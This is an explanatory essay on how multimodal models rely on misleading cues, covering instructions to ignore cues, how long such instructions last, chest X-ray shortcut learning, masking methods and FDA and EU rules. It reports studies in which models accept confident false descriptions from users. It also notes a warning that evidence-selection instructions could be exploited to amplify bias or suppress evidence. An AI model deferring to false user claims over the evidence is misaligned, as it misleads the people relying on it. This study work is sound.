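In Chung and colleagues' example instruction, "do not use speaker identity", the cue can be entangled with the evidence, because pitch helps both to identify a speaker and to express anger or fear. They treated pitch statistics as a surface cue when they built proxy labels for the emotion recordings, but a model that learned to disregard pitch would lose some of the evidence about emotion. They acknowledge that they worked mainly with features that are fairly easy to separate, and that more entangled real-world settings still need testing.

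Sometimes a model fails only because it hasn't captured the evidence it needs. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A classifier using the image network's output identified which of four ways the camera moved only 39.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Classifiers using later layers did no better. Telling such a model to ignore the scenery and attend to the camera movement probably won't help much.

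### Whether a directive lasts

In the conversation about the photograph, the model must ignore the corridor, use it and then ignore it again. *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes two errors the model can make here. *Omission* is breaking an instruction that is still in force, such as using the corridor to identify the headphones. *Residue* is obeying an instruction that no longer applies, such as disregarding the corridor when asked about the building. A test that only counts how many current instructions the model follows can miss residue.

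Residue is especially hard to detect when the old instruction was a prohibition. If a user withdraws "do not use the first person" and the next answer has no "I", the model may still be following the instruction, or the answer may not have needed the word. Yang leaves such cases out of the residue score, and they make up 37.8% of the lapsed instructions in the training data. A test for residue from "ignore the background" therefore needs to withdraw the instruction and then ask a question whose answer is in the background.

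No study seems to have directly tested how long a multimodal model keeps following an instruction about which evidence to use. The closest experiments use rules about the form of the answer. In *MMMT-IF*, Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024) inserted up to six of these rules, such as starting every sentence with a certain letter, into conversations about two to five pictures. On average, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 81% of the rules at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth.

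Some of that fall came from later turns having more rules to satisfy, rather than from forgetting. But when Epstein and colleagues repeated all the rules at the end of the input, the share of rules followed across all turns rose from 47.3% to 73.9% for Gemini, from 64.7% to 85.6% for GPT-4o and from 77.1% to 97.4% for Claude. The rules were the same, so much of the difficulty came from where they were in the conversation.

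Newer models still sometimes stop following spoken instructions. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models kept to such instructions over three to eight turns. Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed 65.3% of these conversations and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.7%, while most other models passed less than 31%. Models would fail less often in ordinary use, because people had deliberately steered each test conversation until GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro failed.

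Evidence from text models is mixed. *SEQUOR* (2026) reports that accuracy on even a single instruction fell by more than 11% between the first and last of 50 turns. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that they kept track of their instructions over four to ten turns but struggled to satisfy several at once. Forgetting may therefore be a fairly small problem in a short conversation with one or two directives.

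Asking the model whether it remembers the directive won't show whether it will follow it. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) found that models could often recite earlier instructions accurately and still fail to follow them. In the examples it examined, the models' attention went mostly to the latest instruction. In *YANAMI*, Wang, Nong and colleagues (2026) found that models that generate images during a conversation sometimes answered a question about a current requirement correctly but produced a picture that didn't meet it.

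Training can help, but the training examples need to look like conversations. *DIAL* (2026) describes two methods that use only single exchanges to train text models to express a requested concept to a chosen degree. One method relies on a line of text before the answer. When that line wasn't repeated in a ten-turn conversation, the model stopped expressing the concept from the second turn onward. Adding one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests reduced this problem. FiLoRA may have the same weakness because its training pairs each input with one instruction.

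Yang trains text models to write down which instructions are in force before they answer. The full method raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3's scores by an average of 14.7 points on multi-turn measures and 8.6 on single-turn ones. An application could get part of the benefit without training by keeping its own list of the instructions in force and adding it to each new question.

### False hints arrive by the same route

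Suppose the user adds, "I'm a nurse, and that's clearly a stethoscope." The model receives this in the same way as "ignore the background", but it is a false claim about the answer. A model that gives more weight to the user's words may follow good instructions more closely but also accept more bad hints.

Sethuraman and colleagues tested false hints on video models. They took 186 videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a true statement about each and plausible false versions of it. Some versions changed the order of events, others an action or a material, such as "wooden" for "glass". The prompt presented the false version as the observation of a video expert and asked whether it was true. These are the shares of false claims rejected:

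| | False claims rejected |
|---|---|
| People | 89.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before instruction tuning | 37.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after instruction tuning | 29.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 25.5% |

Ten of the eleven models did worse than the 50% expected from random answers. The experiment didn't include true claims, so it can't distinguish deference to the user from a general tendency to answer "true". A model that says "true" 70% of the time, regardless of the image or the user, would also reject only 30% of the false claims. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The results do show that these models are unreliable at rejecting a confident false description.

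Instruction tuning teaches a model to do what users ask, so comparing models before and after it matters for anyone who relies on directives. The smaller Qwen2-VL model also rejected fewer false claims after tuning, 25.7% instead of 32.4%. Attention measurements are consistent with this result. A false claim in the prompt reduced the share of attention on the video by about 2 percentage points in the untuned model and about 5 in the tuned ones, with the largest drops in the late layers. The prompts with claims were also longer, which could explain some of the drop but not why it was larger after tuning. Attention is only indirect evidence of what determines the answer, and no experiment here shows that the drop caused the errors.

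An otherwise sensible instruction can also contain a false description, as when a user tells the model to ignore the sign on the left but the sign is on the right. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated one false description over seven turns to each of 20 models. On average, the models corrected 56% of false identities, 41% of false attributes and 15% of false locations. Some models corrected the description less often after its first appearance.

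It's sometimes fine for a model to go along with a user's mistake. If someone calls a train a bus and asks whether it's at a platform, "yes" answers the question they meant to ask. But if a user asks the model to ignore a sign and gives the wrong location for it, a model that doesn't point out the error may ignore the wrong thing, and the user won't find out.

A model that obeys instructions perfectly can also do harm. When Chung and colleagues told FiLoRA to ignore the core evidence, its answers became more sensitive to the cue gates than to the core gates. A mechanism meant to reduce reliance on a cue may therefore also increase that reliance. The researchers warn that someone could exploit this to amplify harmful biases or suppress relevant evidence. A debiased model is less exposed to this risk because instructions don't change its behavior as easily. In the text experiment, a model trained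 with Product of Experts kept giving the true answer when told to use the stereotype.

### A procedure

1. List the questions users are likely to ask. For each known cue, check whether any of those questions needs it as evidence.

2. Use training to remove cues that no question needs, starting with those that users won't notice or can't name. A factory watermark is a good candidate if nobody will ask about it. False descriptions from users are another, as the retraining by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggests, provided the training data includes true descriptions too.

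3. Leave backgrounds, clothing and other cues that are sometimes evidence under the user's control. If a directive proves too weak in tests, a debiasing adapter that the application can switch on for particular questions is a reasonable next step.

4. Keep the standing system prompt short, and use it for rules that apply to every question. It could tell the model to check users' descriptions against the picture, to treat an instruction about evidence as current until the user changes it, and to admit when ignoring something leaves too little to go on. A long list of possible cues is probably a bad idea. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), none of five text models produced an answer that satisfied every rule once there were 80 of them, and the list of cues in the SpurLens experiment made models miss real objects.

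5. Have the application repeat the current directives beside each new question and drop those the user has withdrawn. In the photograph example, it would leave out "ignore the background" for the question about the building and restore it afterwards.

6. Measure reliance with edited pairs at the first turn and again late in a conversation. Include a question that needs the cue after the user has lifted the directive, and add both true and false hints to some of the questions.

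## Choosing for safety-critical use

Users can't tell a model to ignore a cue they don't suspect. This seriously limits test-time instructions in medical imaging, because a model can pick up signs in an X-ray that the doctors reading it have no reason to look at.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

The standard example predates generative multimodal models. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect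 ranking.

A rule that uses only the hospital gets a high AUC. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the other images came from the NIH. If we pair a random pneumonia case with a random other image, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH about 73% of the time, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time. Its AUC should be about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

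A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so a good part of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. On images from a third system, at Indiana University, it scored 0.815. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

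The researchers then varied how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

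Balancing the rates, the same remedy as balancing birds and backgrounds, nearly closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, mostly by lowering the score at the familiar ones. Of the models compared, the balanced one did best in Indiana and worst on the internal test, so a developer who looked only at the internal test would have rejected it. The Indiana results are uncertain because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

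Some of the cues would have been hard to describe in an instruction. A network could separate Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays with 100% accuracy, and the researchers worked out why only after inspecting the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

Zech and colleagues also describe a cue that testing at a new hospital would not expose. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube. Tubes accompany collapsed lungs at other hospitals too, so the model might score well there. But it could miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet, which is when a diagnosis is most useful.

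### Newer medical models often follow the text

Generative models bring another cue, the text that comes with the image. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, gave models a chest X-ray and text from the patient's record and asked whether the case was normal or abnormal. In some tests they swapped in the text or the X-ray of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. These are the accuracies:

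| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen-2 VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching X-ray and text | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Text swapped | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| X-ray swapped | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Text only | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| X-ray only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

When the text pointed the other way, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost exactly 17%. That is the score expected from a model that ignored the X-ray and had been right 83% of the time from the original text. Both models could get some information from the X-ray alone, but it hardly affected their answers when text was available.

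A doctor's notes are real evidence, so a model that follows them isn't always making a mistake. Trusting the notes may have been sensible if they already contained a radiologist's findings. But following them is dangerous when they are wrong or belong to another patient, because the model then gives no useful second opinion.

Irrelevant text affected the strongest models much less. With up to five unrelated reports in the input, such as one on a knee X-ray, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. Accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.66 for LLaVA 1.5, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for MedGemma 1.5, a model adapted for medicine.

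Medical training alone doesn't seem to stop models from relying on text. When the researchers swapped the text, MedGemma 1.5's score fell from 0.79 to 0.26, nearly as far as the general models' scores. They measured this reliance but didn't test a method aimed at reducing it. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) presents one such method, a training method called CORAL. It builds on losses that penalise a model for giving the same answer whatever the image, and uses real images that look similar but have different labels as contrasting examples.

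Ordinary test scores can hide a model's failure to use the image properly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that one medical model did better on questions that require the image when it was given the wrong image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) sorts models into those that use the image, those that ignore it and those whose behaviour is unstable. A hospital could reasonably ask for that classification before asking about any particular cue, because telling a model to ignore the notes is unlikely to help much if it can't read the X-ray.

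### Removing the cue from the input

A third remedy leaves the model unchanged and takes the cue out of the input, by cropping, masking or segmentation. For text this is easy, because the application can simply leave out the notes. The cost is the evidence in them. GPT-5 scored 0.67 without the text, 0.83 with matching text and 0.18 with opposite text. If w is the share of cases with opposite text, removing it pays when

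0.83(1 − w) + 0.18w < 0.67,

which means w must be above about 25%. Few hospitals can have notes that bad. As in the earlier break-even calculation, the threshold falls if errors caused by wrong notes do more harm than other errors.

For pictures, *SegDebias* is a fairly careful version of the idea, designed for CLIP. A detector finds the object from a phrase such as "Photo of a bird", and a segmentation model outlines it. The method then adjusts the pixels outside the outline until the background on its own is equally similar to every caption. If s_i is the similarity between the background and caption i, it minimises

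Σ (s_i − s_j)² over all pairs of captions,

and stops when the largest difference is below 0.001. This takes less than 70 milliseconds on average on one A100 processor. The program then puts the bird back, and CLIP classifies the result.

The adjustment matters because a blank background isn't neutral. These are the results on Waterbirds:

| Picture given to CLIP | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
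| Original | 45.3% | 84.4% |
| Bird only, background masked | 56.5% | 88.9% |
| Background filled with noise | 33.9% | 60.2% |
| Bird pasted onto a random noisy background | 64.3% | 86.2% |
| *SegDebias* | 71.6% | 88.2% |

Masking the background can still leave CLIP biased, because CLIP produces a vector for a black or noisy background too, and that vector can be closer to one caption than to another. Plain masking gave the best average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was 15 points below that of *SegDebias*. In the same comparison, retraining did better still on the worst group, reaching 86.9% with one kind of adapter. With two smaller versions of CLIP, *SegDebias* raised worst-group accuracy by about 9 to 11 points but lowered average accuracy by 5 to 8.

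The method is practical because the user names the bird instead of the cue. Anything outside the bird's outline loses its influence, including cues nobody has thought of. But it needs a fixed list of captions to balance, so the method doesn't transfer directly to a generative model that answers in its own words.

Erasing a misleading cue works only if the cue and the evidence are in different places, and in medical images they often aren't. A chest tube can run across the part of the lung where a collapse would show, and software that erases the tube has to fill the gap with made-up tissue. *SegDebias* leaves such entangled features to future work.

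Cues that identify the hospital are also hard to crop out. Zech and colleagues found that a metal marker in the corner of the image was a strong clue. But when they divided the network's view of each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Each region also receives information from its surroundings, so the cues may be less widespread than this. Even so, removing the marker would probably not be enough to hide the hospital.

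Editing images to remove misleading cues can create new ones. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists misleading cues in medical test questions, including arrows, brand names and markers showing how a technician took the image. It recommends masking some of them, but warns that blur, seams and missing anatomy can also become cues. For example, if software erases tubes mainly from images of patients with collapsed lungs, the smudge it leaves will predict a collapsed lung about as well as the tube did.

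### When nobody gives a directive

Chung and colleagues argue that safety-critical settings need control at test time, but they didn't test any such setting. There is a good case for debiasing in training instead, because some safety-critical systems have no user to type an instruction, such as an overnight system that sorts X-rays by urgency or a car's camera system between one frame and the next.

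Let R be the model's reliance on a cue without a directive, q the share of uses without one, and e the share of the reliance that a directive removes. The average reliance left is

R·[q + (1 − q)(1 − e)].

As an invented example, suppose R = 0.30, q = 0.2 and e = 0.6. The remaining reliance is 0.30 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.156. Even a perfect directive, with e = 1, would leave 0.06, because a fifth of the uses don't include it. To match a retrained model with a reliance of 0.10 in every use, the directive would have to remove 83% of the reliance in the uses that include it.

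Directives have rarely come close to that. In the SpurLens experiment, naming the strongest cue gave an e of about 0.5 for Qwen2-VL and 0.06 for Llama-3.2, if the gap in false reports is a rough measure of reliance.

The formula also gives only an average, and people may forget the directive most often when reliance is highest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the uses are at night. Reliance without a directive is 0.40 at night and 0.20 by day, perhaps because night patients arrive with more equipment attached. Staff leave out the directive in 50% of night cases and 10% of day cases. With e = 0.6, the remaining reliance is 0.28 at night and 0.09 by day. The average of about 0.19 would meet a limit of 0.20, even though reliance at night exceeds it.

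A developer can put the directive in the system prompt, which brings q close to zero. The directive then applies to every question, including those where the cue is evidence, so it loses the flexibility that was the main reason to prefer it. It is still easier to change than a retrained model, but e limits how well it can work.

A model trained to follow directives also needs a safe default. Chung and colleagues report that, with a neutral directive, FiLoRA's answers were almost as sensitive to the cue gates as to the core gates. A medical product would be safer if the model were trained to use the core evidence when it receives no directive, and to use anything else only when explicitly asked.

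Masking doesn't require the user to remember anything. It fails when the segmentation misses the cue or cuts off part of the evidence. For masking, q is roughly the share of images in which the segmentation misses the cue.

### What to test before release

A developer can test a retrained model that takes no directives by running the edited pairs through it once, but a model that accepts free text may behave differently with each wording. Restrepo and colleagues gave each model four prompts with the same meaning and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the tests that swapped images and texts, GPT-5 scored 0.753 and MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.420. If a model's answers are split evenly between normal and abnormal, two wordings would produce different answers in about 12% of cases for GPT-5 and 29% for MedGemma 1.5.

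GPT-5's agreement score across wordings rose to 0.947 in the tests with irrelevant reports, where the wordings led to different answers in about 3% of cases. The two experiments used different prompts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, directives are meant for cases with conflicting evidence, and a developer shouldn't assume that wordings which agree on easy cases will also agree on those.

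Developers can't test every sentence a doctor might type, but they can use a sample to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If a developer draws n wordings at random from real use and all of them pass, the developer can be 95% confident that the share of wordings that fail is below 3/n. That limit is 5% for 60 wordings and 1% for 300. It holds only while users keep writing in the same way.

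A menu is a better solution. If doctors can choose only "ignore tubes" or "ignore the earlier report", the developer can test each choice and each combination. A menu suits FiLoRA particularly well because its gates depend only on the directive. Five menu entries produce five fixed sets of weights, which the developer can test as five models. If users could tick five boxes independently, there would be 32 sets to test.

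Even a single retrained model needs several kinds of test:

- Images from hospitals that supplied no training data, to detect reliance on the signs of a hospital.
- Patients in whom the usual cue is missing, such as those with an untreated collapsed lung, since another hospital's ordinary images may not reveal this problem.
- Poor images. In *MedFM-Robust* (2026), MedGemma's accuracy at locating things in medical images, after fine-tuning for that task, fell from 65.4% to 22.3% when the researchers degraded the images. General models couldn't do the task without fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the weakness.
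- Findings outside the question, which narrow tasks made models less likely to report in the earlier chest-image experiment. A directive to ignore tubes should not stop a model from reporting a tube in the wrong place.

If developers use masking, they have to test the segmentation and the model together, because a segmentation error can show up as a confident answer from the model.

### A cue found after release

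Suppose a manufacturer learns that its detector for collapsed lungs relies on chest tubes. Technically, the quickest response is to add an instruction to the system prompt, which takes minutes. Retraining requires images of untreated patients and a new round of tests. But medical devices are also subject to rules about changes.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer seek approval for some device changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts: the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The current version of the guidance, reissued in August 2025, has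 the same three parts (FDA, 2025). Its recommendations don't bind manufacturers to one approach.

Retraining fits this system well, since the 2024 text lists retraining on new data from the intended patients as a change that a plan may cover. Test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. Such a test would have exposed the flaw in the detector that Zech and colleagues studied. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. If the new version fails a test for reasons the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. The FDA also suggests considering how to return devices to an earlier version.

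A manufacturer can't name a cue in its plan before anyone has found it. It could presumably commit to a procedure, such as adding images from any group of patients in which the detector does badly, and releasing the new version only if accuracy rises for that group without falling elsewhere by more than a stated margin. This is an inference, and the FDA might find such a plan too open, since it asks for a limited number of specific changes. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software for ventilator settings as planned but has to use a different method to establish the right answers, so it needs a new submission. Retraining a detector not to rely on chest tubes could run into the same problem if the new images had to be labeled differently.

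It is less clear how these rules apply to directives, and what follows is also inference. The system prompt is part of the device, so a manufacturer that changes it in a way that could significantly affect safety would seem to need either a plan that covers the change or a new submission. Being able to change a directive quickly may therefore be little advantage. A doctor's own directive is an input to the device rather than a change to it, so evidence that the device works with the permitted wordings would belong in the original submission. A new masking step might fit into a plan, because the guidance mentions limited transformations of the input, such as normalisation.

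More specific rules for generative devices may follow. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper to gather views on how to assess the devices' risks, evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA proposes to consider how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Independence matters especially for directives, since a device that acts on its own has nobody to give it one. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

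The most sensible first step for the detector that relies on tubes is probably to warn users that it may miss untreated patients and, if necessary, to stop using it for those patients. A tested instruction or mask can reduce the harm while the manufacturer retrains the model, subject to the same rules on changes.

### Who answers for an error

A product that needs an instruction to be safe relies on the doctor to prevent errors, even though the doctor knows the least about the model. It also makes responsibility harder to assign. If a retrained detector misses a collapsed lung, the error is easier to trace to the manufacturer, which chose the training data, ran the tests and released the model. But if the detector would have been right had the doctor typed "ignore the tube", the manufacturer could blame the doctor for leaving out the instruction, and the doctor could fairly reply that nobody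 had explained the cue.

The European Union's AI Act places most duties on the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and some on the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could affect health and safety, and to take account of the setting where people will use the system. The system must be suitably accurate and robust, and the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits and override it.

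Lawmakers have since postponed these duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the new dates are December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems in eight listed categories and August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products, which presumably include much medical imaging software. The standalone systems' duties on risk management, data and human oversight are unchanged. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

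None of these duties names a remedy, so we again have to infer what they require for misleading cues. The duties on data suggest that providers should find and correct such cues before release. A provider that knew 91% of its pneumonia cases came from one hospital would be unlikely to meet them by advising users to type "ignore the hospital". The duty on oversight gives directives a role, because they let a doctor ask for a second reading that leaves out the notes or the tube. But a directive alone is weak oversight, because the doctor can't tell from the answer whether the model followed it. The doctor still needs to be able to look at the image and reject the result.

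Hospitals that adapt a model themselves may take on more responsibility than they expect. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a deployer that substantially modifies another company's system, or repurposes it for a high-risk use, takes on the provider's obligations. Fine-tuning a general model to read X-rays would probably count. Writing a system prompt that turns a general chatbot into an X-ray reader might also count, because it changes the system's purpose even though it doesn't alter the weights. A doctor who types one directive into an approved product, while following its instructions for use, presumably changes neither the system nor its purpose.

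In the United States, if a manufacturer departs from its authorised change plan, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. Liability law, rather than either set of rules, determines who compensates an injured patient. A record of the model version, the system prompt, any masking and the exact directive used for each answer would help in any such dispute. With a retrained model and no directives, the version number and the image are nearly enough to reproduce the error.
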